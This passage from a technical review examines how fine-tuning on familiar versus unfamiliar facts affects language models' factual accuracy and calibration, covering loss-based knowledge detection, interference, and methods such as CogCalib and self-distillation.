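SliCK also requires more than 15 million generated answers for the full dataset, and it works only for questions with short answers. A paragraph in an instruction dataset may contain ten facts, some familiar to the model and some not. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to Alpaca. They had a language model flag examples containing factual knowledge, wrote short questions from those examples, and applied SliCK to the questions. Other methods compare sampled responses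 or estimate the probability of individual claims.

### How well loss reproduces the test

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wanted to treat familiar examples differently during training because they had found that these examples tend to cause overconfidence. Generating many answers at each step to identify them would have been too slow, so they tested whether loss could replace repeated sampling.

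Their rule classifies an example as known if its loss is at or below a threshold *t*. To set the threshold, they kept a separate set of 80 to 1,000 examples, depending on the dataset. The model answered each question, and they recorded its loss on the correct answer and whether its own answer was right. They then chose the threshold that maximised

$$\mathrm{TPR}(t) + \mathrm{TNR}(t)$$

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of known examples that the rule identifies and TNR (the true negative rate) is the share of unknown ones. Because the model learns during training, they updated the threshold regularly, for instance after each epoch. The results below are for Llama 3 8B, averaged over the course of training.

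| Data | Accuracy | Known identified | Unknown identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five multiple-choice datasets | 98.7–99.5% | 98.6–99.5% | 98.2–99.6% |
| HotpotQA, general knowledge | 83.6% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| MedMCQA, medical questions | 83.7% | 79.8% | 87.8% |

(MedMCQA is normally multiple-choice, but Wang and colleagues removed the options and used the text of the right one as the answer.)

The 99% accuracy on multiple-choice data is weak evidence that loss can identify known facts in written responses, because loss and correctness are almost the same measurement on multiple-choice questions. When a question has two options and the model gives all its probability to them, it chooses the right one exactly when that option's probability is above 0.5, which is equivalent to a loss below 0.693. With four options, the model is always right if the correct option's probability is above 0.5 and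 always wrong if it is below 0.25, so only the cases in between are uncertain.

The open-ended results are more relevant to instruction tuning. At 84% accuracy, the rule is useful but still misclassifies many examples. Suppose a dataset has 7,000 known examples and 3,000 unknown ones, and the rule does as well as it did on HotpotQA. It would label about 4,160 examples as unknown, but roughly 1,440 of those (35%) would be known. Most of the errors are of this kind, as one would expect if unusual wording often makes a known fact look unfamiliar.

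Accuracy may be lower still on an ordinary dataset. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues counted only HighlyKnown facts as known and left out the MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown ones, which made up 40% of Gekhman and colleagues' questions. If they calculated these accuracies in the same way, they excluded the hardest cases. To set the threshold, a developer would also need some questions with known answers, whereas perplexity filters and IFD selection need none.

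### The effect of adapting to the answer style

Loss worked much better on open-ended questions after the model had adapted to the style of the answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it briefly on the task before they calculated the first threshold. They measured the effect by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown example has a higher loss than a randomly chosen known one:

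$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\big(L_{\text{unknown}} > L_{\text{known}}\big)$$

The AUROC is the fraction of known-unknown pairs in which the unknown example has the higher loss, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If two known examples have losses of 0.5 and 1.2, and two unknown ones have losses of 0.9 and 2.0, the unknown example has the higher loss in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

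Brief adaptation raised AUROC from 0.729 to 0.888 on HotpotQA and from 0.712 to 0.908 on MedMCQA. On HotpotQA, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 27% to 11%. So before adaptation, loss was probably measuring unfamiliar style in good part.

The adaptation has to be short, because the model will eventually learn the unknown facts too, and its loss on them will fall. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest there is enough time, since their models learned the question-and-answer format in the first one or two epochs and most of the new facts later.

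Self-guided selection begins with a similar step, a brief training on 1,000 examples. Li and colleagues wanted to give the model a basic ability to follow instructions, but the training should also reduce surprise from format. They judged the step by the quality of the final model's answers and didn't test whether it helped IFD separate familiar facts from unfamiliar ones. Ren and colleagues' self-aligned perplexity adjusts for style without training.

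### Knowledge that likelihood misses

A model can give a low probability to an answer it has some knowledge of, even after it has adapted to the style. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared output probabilities with a "probe", a simple classifier trained on separate questions to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. For each of about 1,700 test questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They measured knowledge of each question as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scored higher, much like an AUROC for a single question.

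One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave the wrong answer "BMW" a length-normalised probability of 0.873, and gave the correct answers "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" 0.110 and 0.001. The probabilities for "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" correspond to perplexities of about 1.15 and 1,000. Length-normalised probability put the correct answer first in only two of the eight answer pairs, while the probe did so in all eight.

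Across three models, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. SliCK would probably classify such a fact as Unknown because it measures whether a model can produce an answer, while the probe measures whether the model's activations distinguish a supplied answer from others.

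### Low perplexity and truth

A likely response can also be false. If a training example gave "BMW" as the maker of the Volvo B58, a filter that keeps low-perplexity responses would easily accept it, but would treat the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", as noise.

A theorem shows that some failures of this kind are unavoidable. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that has to copy a string of zeros and ones. Their result covers a wide class of Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Suppose the model can copy one endless string correctly, however much of it appears in the prompt, and gives every correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ (with γ below 0.5). Then for any small ε, and any sufficiently large length *N*, there is another string β of that length which the model copies wrongly,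 even though

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(\beta) < -\log(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon$$

Here PPL(β) is the perplexity of the correct copy of β. If the model is completely certain about the first string, γ is 0, and PPL(β) approaches 1 as the strings get longer.

The proof uses an earlier theorem, which shows that these models give nearly the same next-token probabilities for two long prompts that end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their symbols. So if we change one bit in a long string, the model will still output the original string, and the copy will be wrong at the changed bit. That mistake adds a limited amount to the total loss, so dividing by *N* makes its effect on the average as small as we like when *N* is large enough.

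The same argument applies to a faulty training example. If the prompt contains the changed string and the response contains the original, the response is wrong, but the model still assigns each bit of the response a high probability. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern when they asked Gemma 3 4B to copy strings of zeros, with and without a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the perplexities of the two versions converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply.

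The theorem is about copying long strings, so it doesn't establish how often low-perplexity statements of fact are false. But averaging can hide a factual error in the same way. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to 299 tokens of a 300-token biography and 0.001 to the last token, which is a wrong year. The perplexity is 1.46, compared with 1.43 if the last token also had a probability of 0.7. Many differences in style would change the perplexity more.

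Perplexity is also an unreliable guide to which of two models knows more, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Veličković and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence *c*, and is right a fraction *a* of the time. The logarithm of its perplexity on the correct answers is

$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

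A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.65, while one that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.98 has a perplexity of 1.83. The second model is more accurate but has a worse score because perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes.

Perplexity and accuracy may agree on familiar kinds of data and diverge elsewhere. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to detect whether strings of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of ones, and saved 50 versions during training. On new strings of similar length, versions with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate (the correlation between log-perplexity and the study's accuracy score was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities.

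## How unfamiliar examples affect factual errors

A filter that keeps surprising responses will probably keep more unfamiliar facts than a random draw would, even though the score isn't a reliable way to identify them. Models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and as they learn them, they start to get wrong some questions they could answer before. The filter could therefore make a model less reliable on facts that don't appear in the fine-tuning data.

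### Varying the share of unknown facts

Later studies build on an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. They labelled questions with SliCK, then built training sets of 6,142 questions in which the share of Unknown questions ranged from 0% to 100%. Every set had the same mix of 12 question types, such as where a person was born. They trained PaLM 2-S on each set for 50 epochs and tested it on new questions of the same types.

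The training sets contain no answers to the test questions, so a tuned model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. When one tuned model answers fewer questions correctly than another, almost all of the difference comes from questions the base model could answer. Gekhman and colleagues count these errors as hallucinations because the model gives a wrong answer despite having already learned the right one.

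This design and the later experiments that follow it measure lost correct answers, not calibration. Wang, Shi and colleagues found the opposite for ECE, with familiar examples causing the overconfidence.

Unknown examples reduced accuracy more when training lasted longer. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the models had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, removing the Unknown examples from a training set made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models had learned all the examples, and models trained with Unknown examples were less accurate than those trained on the same set without them. The gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

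Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one category at a time. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly.

| Training examples | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown, best point | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
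| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 epochs of training on Unknown examples, the model got almost half of the HighlyKnown questions wrong. Stopping early avoided nearly all of the drop in accuracy. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave higher overall accuracy than training on HighlyKnown examples, the most familiar ones, mainly because the model answered 69.9% of the MaybeKnown test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% after HighlyKnown training.

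To estimate the size of the effect, Gekhman and colleagues recorded after each epoch how many training examples the model had learned, and fitted a linear rule:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. Learning unknown examples that make up a tenth of the set is associated with a loss of about 0.8 accuracy points, and learning the same number of known examples with a gain of about 0.7. On seven question types that never appeared in training, the coefficients were smaller (3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones) but had the same signs, so learning unfamiliar facts about where places are can make a model worse at answering who founded a company.

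Training on a small selected subset may have the same effect as early stopping because it takes few updates. At 128 examples per update, the best point in these experiments came after roughly 240 to 480 updates, while three epochs on the top 5% of Alpaca take about 61. This comparison is rough because the models and learning rates differ. Other experiments also found damage sooner.

### The format first, the facts later

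Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and a cleaner split. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts of four types, such as the country a place is in. They then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts of the same types.

The model learned the question-and-answer format in the first epoch or two. By then it got nearly all the known training facts right, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Held-out accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned nearly all of them. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed high throughout, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the drop.

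| Training | Unknown training facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Both, updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Both, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

The last two rows show remedies that don't change the training data. One is to train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model then learns the format but hardly any new facts. The other is self-distillation, in which the developer saves a copy of the model after one epoch on known facts, then penalises the model during later training if its output probabilities differ from the copy's. The model still learned the new facts and forgot far fewer old ones. A developer who wants the model to learn new facts can therefore use self-distillation instead of filtering those facts out.

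Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, lost less accuracy. They scored 85–86% on the held-out facts after mixed training, compared with 95–97% after training on known facts only.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the base model knew less securely. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, it dropped from about 64% to 43% in the 1.5B model. But accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts was higher after mixed training (about 14%) than after training on HighlyKnown facts alone (4–5%). This result and the good results from MaybeKnown training are a reason not to keep only the examples a model knows best.

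### The test on Alpaca

Instruction data contains fewer bare facts than these training sets, so Kaplan and colleagues also tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples for five epochs. They tested it on 229 short questions about facts in Alpaca, all of them HighlyKnown to the base model. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.9% after three epochs, then fell to 79.5%.

The model answered 188 questions correctly at the start, 199 at its peak and 182 at the end. It finished only six below where it began, so most of the 7.4-point drop was the loss of an earlier gain. The drop is also slightly exaggerated, because the peak is the highest of several noisy measurements. A developer who stopped after three epochs, as Li and colleagues did with their IFD subsets, would have seen no loss.

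The test also lacks a run on Alpaca without the unfamiliar facts, the comparison that mattered most in the controlled experiment. Self-distillation and attention-only training limited the fall to 1.7 and 0.9 points, which suggests the same cause but doesn't prove it. More direct evidence comes from another instruction dataset, where *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) found that training only on familiar claims made long answers more accurate.

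### Guessing, capacity or interference

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for these errors, and each suggests a different way to filter data.

One is that the model learns to guess. If it can't connect an unfamiliar question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this an intelligent "blind guess". For supervised training it is the distribution *P* that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar examples without looking at the questions:

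$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} -\log P(y_i)$$

The best blind guess gives each response a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. If a fifth of them have the answer "London", it gives "London" a probability of 0.2.

Kang and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards 50% B and 50% C. When the training answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over all four letters, the predictions moved towards 25% each. When Kang and colleagues changed the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions to "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as the questions became less familiar. Placing the same number of "I don't know" labels at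 random did not have this effect.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on a set that was half Unknown. At the best point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without relabelling, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Relabelling therefore reduced wrong answers from 57% to 22% of all test questions, but it also reduced right answers from 43% to 36%. If guessing is the problem, a filter can keep unfamiliar questions as long as their responses express uncertainty. A filter that favours long, detailed responses on unfamiliar subjects would teach the model to invent details.

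The second explanation is that the model has little capacity left, so new facts displace old ones. If so, the number of new facts would matter much more than which facts they are, and a subset of a few thousand examples should do little harm whatever it contained.

The third is interference. A model represents similar people or places in similar ways, so changing its weights to store a fact about one can disturb what it has stored about another. On this view, filtering matters most for new facts that resemble those the model needs to keep.

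### Invented places and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues used invented places, each assigned to a real country, to tell the explanations apart. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording and training were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

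Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on held-out real places by 39 points when the new places had realistic names, and by about 4 points when they had random identifiers. Even a thousand places with realistic names lowered accuracy by several points. A shortage of capacity should have caused similar losses in both cases, since the number of facts was the same. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random labels made almost no difference, so what mattered was how closely the new places resembled real ones.

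A further test with 10,000 facts replaced one or two tokens in the name of each name-like place with random tokens. The similarity below is the cosine between the base model's representations of invented places and real cities before any tuning.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
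| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Let *k* be the vector that represents a place and *u* the vector for a possible answer. One training step on new place *j*, with answer *a*, changes the score of answer *y* for an old place *h* by

$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

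where η is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to how similarly the model represents Bergadena and Milan.

The typical disturbance from *M* new facts grows with the square root of the product of *M* and the mean squared overlap, so doubling the overlap has the same effect as quadrupling the number of facts. The model forgets an old fact when the disturbance exceeds the right answer's original margin over the alternatives. This would explain why MaybeKnown facts, which presumably have smaller margins, were affected more.

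The formula is only a rough guide, and Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative. With the similarities in the table, it predicts more forgetting from a million random identifiers than from 10,000 name-like places, but the observed losses were about 4 points for the identifiers and 10 for the places. The overlap that causes forgetting must be much smaller for random identifiers than the measured similarity, perhaps because part of that similarity is common to all text.

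Interference is the best-supported explanation for the loss of known facts. The experiment is weaker evidence against learned guessing, because a model could learn to guess only when it sees a strange identifier and not carry that over to real names. But Kang and colleagues were mostly explaining the form of a model's answers to questions about facts it never knew. Both explanations could be right, in which case a filter that favours unfamiliar facts would cause both kinds of error.

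### When a whole type of fact is unfamiliar

The overall share of unfamiliar facts may matter less than how they are distributed. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them through further pretraining, then fine-tuned it for three epochs on questions about facts it knew. In four other runs, they made every fact of one type unknown to the model.

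Accuracy on known facts of the affected type fell from 54% to 25%, averaged over the four runs. It fell by less than 2 points on the other three types, and it fell from 20% to 16% on real facts from Wikidata. Runs with real facts in training showed the same pattern.

Dang and colleagues then made only part of one type unknown. When they kept the remaining known examples of that type, accuracy fell gradually as the unknown share rose. It fell sharply when they removed those known examples, even if few unknown ones were left. The sharp fall may partly reflect how few training examples of that type remained, but it is still a warning against selecting only the most surprising answers. A filter that does this for birthplaces, for instance, removes the familiar answers that would have limited the loss of accuracy. Selecting the top-scoring examples within each cluster improves coverage but wouldn't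 prevent this.

Dang and colleagues trace the loss of accuracy to changes in attention. After training on unknown facts, the model attended less to the person's name in the question, which makes sense if the name hadn't helped it predict the answer. This looks like the learned guessing that Kang and colleagues describe, and three epochs may be too few for the model to have memorised the new facts instead. Attention to names doesn't fully explain accuracy, though. When Dang and colleagues penalised changes in the attention layers' outputs, accuracy on the Wikidata questions improved even though attention to names fell further.

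The order of the training examples also mattered. In one test, 80% of the examples were unknown and 20% known. Putting the known examples last gave much better results than shuffling them in, and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts. A developer who has already selected unfamiliar data could therefore recover some of the lost accuracy by training on familiar examples last.

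### Why 240 examples beat 1,920

Fine-tuning can reduce factual accuracy within a single epoch if the model sees enough unfamiliar examples. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), Ye, Yang and colleagues tuned five Llama models for one epoch on questions about places, with 8 examples per update. They sorted the training facts into five groups by how often the base model completed them correctly, and averaged accuracy over five matching groups of test questions.

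They report that accuracy peaked at 240 examples whichever group the training facts came from, and that models trained on 1,920 did up to 14 points worse. But the size of the fall depended heavily on how well the base model knew the facts. These are the Llama 3 8B results from their follow-up analysis:

| How often the base model was right about the training facts | 240 examples | 1,920 examples |
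|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| Up to 25% | 58.0 | 52.4 |
| 25–50% | 59.3 | 58.8 |
| 50–75% | 59.1 | 57.7 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 |

Only the two least familiar groups show a large fall, and the most familiar group improved slightly, so these figures don't justify limiting training to 240 examples. The choice of facts made a difference of about 5 points with 240 examples and almost 14 with 1,920. A selection score that happens to favour unfamiliar facts could therefore look harmless in a small trial but do serious harm when the developer uses more data.

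Training on moderately familiar facts again gave the best overall results. In the main experiment with 1,920 examples, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 93% of the best-known test questions after training on the most familiar facts, 91% after training on moderately familiar facts and 83% after training on the least familiar. On test facts that the base model had completed correctly up to a quarter of the time, it scored 37% after training on moderately familiar facts and 24% after training on the most familiar.

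Ye and colleagues recovered at least some of the lost answers from the model trained on 1,920 of the least familiar facts. They restored the original values of the 20% of its parameters that had changed most, and accuracy rose from 45.0% to 54.8%. The base model's knowledge was therefore still largely there, but fine-tuning had made it harder to retrieve.

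## How familiar examples affect confidence

Filtering out unfamiliar facts protects a model's existing knowledge, but the model can already answer nearly all of the remaining examples correctly. Wang and colleagues used loss to separate known examples from unknown ones and found that training on the known examples makes a model overconfident.

### Varying the share of known examples

Wang and colleagues took their known and unknown examples from SliCK's two extreme categories, HighlyKnown and Unknown. They built six training sets of equal size, with unknown-to-known ratios of 5:0, 4:1, 3:2, 2:3, 1:4 and 0:5.

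In the main experiment they tuned Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA (OBQA), a multiple-choice test of elementary science. They measured ECE on OBQA and on two tests not used in training, ARC-Challenge (ARC-C; harder science questions) and MathQA (maths word problems). They used the probability of the first output token as the measure of confidence. ECE got worse on all three tests as the known share rose, and even the step from 5:0 to 4:1 made it somewhat worse. Accuracy followed no clear pattern.

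Wang and colleagues also found the trend in ECE in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, and when they trained on MathQA or on medical questions with written answers. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but updating all the weights gave the same result. Training on a random sample of OBQA, with its natural mix of known and unknown questions, produced an ECE between the two extremes throughout training.

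### Why confidence outruns accuracy

When Llama 3 8B trained on known OBQA questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps (about 400 examples at the listed batch size of 2), but its average confidence kept rising. On unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

This rise in confidence lowers the training loss. Suppose a model already gives the right option a probability of 0.7. It chooses that option, so further training can't improve its accuracy on the question. But raising the probability to 0.95 lowers the loss from 0.357 to 0.051, and the loss only reaches zero at a probability of 1. So the optimiser keeps raising the probability, and the higher confidence carries over to test questions that the model gets wrong.

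Wang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that known examples are close to what the model learned in pretraining, so it fits them quickly. The way they chose the examples probably matters too. Take a model that has the same confidence *c* in its preferred answer to every training question, and suppose that this answer is right a fraction *a* of the time. Its average loss is

$$-a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c)$$

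which is lowest when *c* = *a*. In a set of HighlyKnown questions, *a* is close to 1 by construction, so the best confidence on the training data is also close to 1. If the model then gets 80% of the test questions right, it will be overconfident by almost 20 points. Unknown questions are ones the model always got wrong, so each of them penalises its preferred answer until it learns a different one. If this account is right, any filter that keeps examples where the model already agrees with the dataset should raise confidence, and a low-perplexity filter is one of these.

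Training on known examples also made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. After training on known data, average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers, while training on unknown data left a clear gap between the two. At step 600, the AUROC (the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one) was 0.85 after training on unknown data and 0.77 after training on known data.

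This difference matters because it is hard to correct afterwards. The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It can lower confidence in all the answers, but it mostly preserves their ranking by confidence.

### Deleting known examples

Removing some of the known examples does not always improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed 25% of them, ECE improved on ARC-C but got worse on OBQA. They suspect the best amount to remove differs between datasets, which would make it hard to set a general rule.

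Deletion is also a weaker change than the one in their main experiment, where unknown examples replaced known ones. If 90% of a dataset is known, deleting a quarter of the known examples only reduces their share to 87%. Deletion also shrinks the training set, which can change calibration by itself. Accuracy improved as they deleted more known data, so deletion may still be worth trying for accuracy.

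### CogCalib

Wang and colleagues instead keep every example and discourage high confidence on the known ones. Their method, CogCalib, adds a penalty to the usual training loss whenever an example's loss is at or below *t*, the threshold they use to identify known examples:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+I\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}},\qquad I=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the example's loss}\le t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

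Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$ is the penalty and α sets its strength.

The researchers tried three existing penalties. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the right token from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other tokens. A variant with a margin penalises the model only when its top score exceeds the others by more than a set amount. The entropy penalty rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely. The table gives ECE in percentage points for Llama 3 8B, trained and tested on each dataset. WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify the noun a pronoun refers to, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions.

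| Dataset | Standard tuning | Temperature scaling | CogCalib, smoothing | CogCalib, margin | CogCalib, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| ARC-C | 16.5 | 12.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| WinoGrande, small | 20.5 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 14.8 | 11.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| BoolQ | 9.5 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 7.7 |

With label smoothing, CogCalib reduced the average ECE from 14.5 to 4.5 points. Compared with standard tuning, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points and in some cases rose by as much as 2.3. No single penalty was best in every setting.

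CogCalib also lowered ECE on subjects far from the training data. After training on OBQA, ECE on psychology questions from MMLU was 23.4 with standard tuning and between 9.5 and 14.8 with CogCalib. In a run on HotpotQA, temperature scaling with the temperature that suited the training task raised ECE on OBQA from 12.7 to 40.7, while CogCalib lowered it to between 3.8 and 11.5.

(The paper's results for Mistral 7B on subjects outside its training data are identical to those for Llama 2 13B, which looks like a copying error. Its results on the training tasks are separate and show similar gains.)

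Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues applied the confidence penalty to all the data instead of only the known examples, or to a random set as large as the known set. In a test with 1,000 medical questions, penalising confidence on known examples barely changed accuracy on other tasks, while penalising it on unknown examples consistently lowered accuracy. A model apparently needs to fit the unknown examples fully to benefit from them.

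*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) also uses the loss without deleting data, in this case to adjust the learning rate. In one setting, standard tuning raised the Brier score of stated confidence on TruthfulQA by 14.7 points, and the adaptive rate limited the rise to 9.1. Adjusting the learning rate is therefore an alternative to a low-confidence penalty, though most of the increase in error remained.

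### More errors but better calibration

Unfamiliar facts made models less accurate in Gekhman and colleagues' and Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, yet unknown examples improved calibration here. These results are compatible because the error rate and calibration are different quantities. Take two invented models that answer the same 1,000 questions, each with the same confidence every time:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Wrong answers | ECE | Brier score |
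|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, familiar data | 0.80 | 0.92 | 200 | 0.12 | 0.174 |
| Model B, unfamiliar data | 0.74 | 0.77 | 260 | 0.03 | 0.193 |

Model B makes 60 more false statements than model A, but its confidence is a much better guide to how often it is right. An application that shows only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 will show all 200 of model A's errors and none of model B's answers, including the 740 right ones.

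Model A has the better Brier score because the score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. For a model with accuracy *a* and constant confidence *c*, it equals *a*(1 − *a*) + (*c* − *a*)², and A's advantage in the first term outweighs its larger gap in the second. A developer could also lower A's confidence to 0.80 with temperature scaling, but no rescaling would correct B's extra errors. A would therefore usually be the better starting point if the two models ranked their answers equally well, though Wang and colleagues' AUROC results give reason to doubt that they would.

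The experiments also differ in ways that affect accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues saw serious damage only after many epochs, once the model had memorised the new facts, whereas Wang and colleagues' main comparison covers 600 steps. The two studies also used different kinds of "unknown" examples. A model can fail an OBQA question because it reasons badly from facts it has learned, and correcting its reasoning needn't disturb other facts the way teaching it a new birthplace might.

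### From short questions to instruction data

Wang and colleagues tested only models that were already instruction-tuned, and such models tend to be overconfident. Training that lowers confidence will improve their ECE almost regardless of its other effects. The same training could worsen the ECE of a base model that starts out calibrated or underconfident.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, provide some evidence of this. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own answers for two epochs, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. To remove the model's initial overconfidence, they fitted a temperature at the start and kept it fixed. At the end, they measured "drift", mean confidence minus accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions. When they replaced half of the model's answers in each round with the dataset's reference answers, the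 model became strongly underconfident, with a drift of −0.190. Many of the reference answers must have contradicted the model's own. Training on such examples can therefore worsen the calibration of a model that starts out calibrated.

The same study includes the closest test of selection by familiarity. Sumit and colleagues compared keeping the half of each round's answers in which the model was most confident with keeping a random half, using the same number of steps. Drift was +0.046 for the confident half and −0.003 for the random half. Accuracy and AUROC (0.725 and 0.721) were about the same, so only the overall level of confidence changed. The result for the confident half comes from a single run, but it is more than two standard deviations from the random-half average.

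Their explanation starts from a property of the training loss. If a model trains on exact random samples of its own output, the expected gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=0$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4. Its samples will contain the two answers in those proportions, so the loss on them is lowest at the probabilities the model already assigns. If a filter keeps only the more probable answer, the loss is lowest when "Canberra" has a probability of 1. A low-perplexity filter on responses from other sources should also shift probability towards the more probable answer, because it favours what the model would probably have written. The size of this effect is unclear, since most of those responses will still differ from the model's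 own.

The answer to a multiple-choice question is either known or unknown, but a long response can mix familiar and unfamiliar facts with hundreds of tokens of ordinary wording. Training on a familiar kind of prose could therefore raise token probabilities without raising the model's confidence in the facts. Wang and colleagues' medical questions had only short written answers.

Studies of general instruction data show confidence rising faster than accuracy. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on two broad instruction datasets and tested them on Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. The figures are expected calibration error (ECE), and "smoothed" means they applied label smoothing to the whole dataset.

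| Base model | Before tuning | OpenHermes | Tülu 3 | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tülu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 | 0.043 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.032 | 0.038 |

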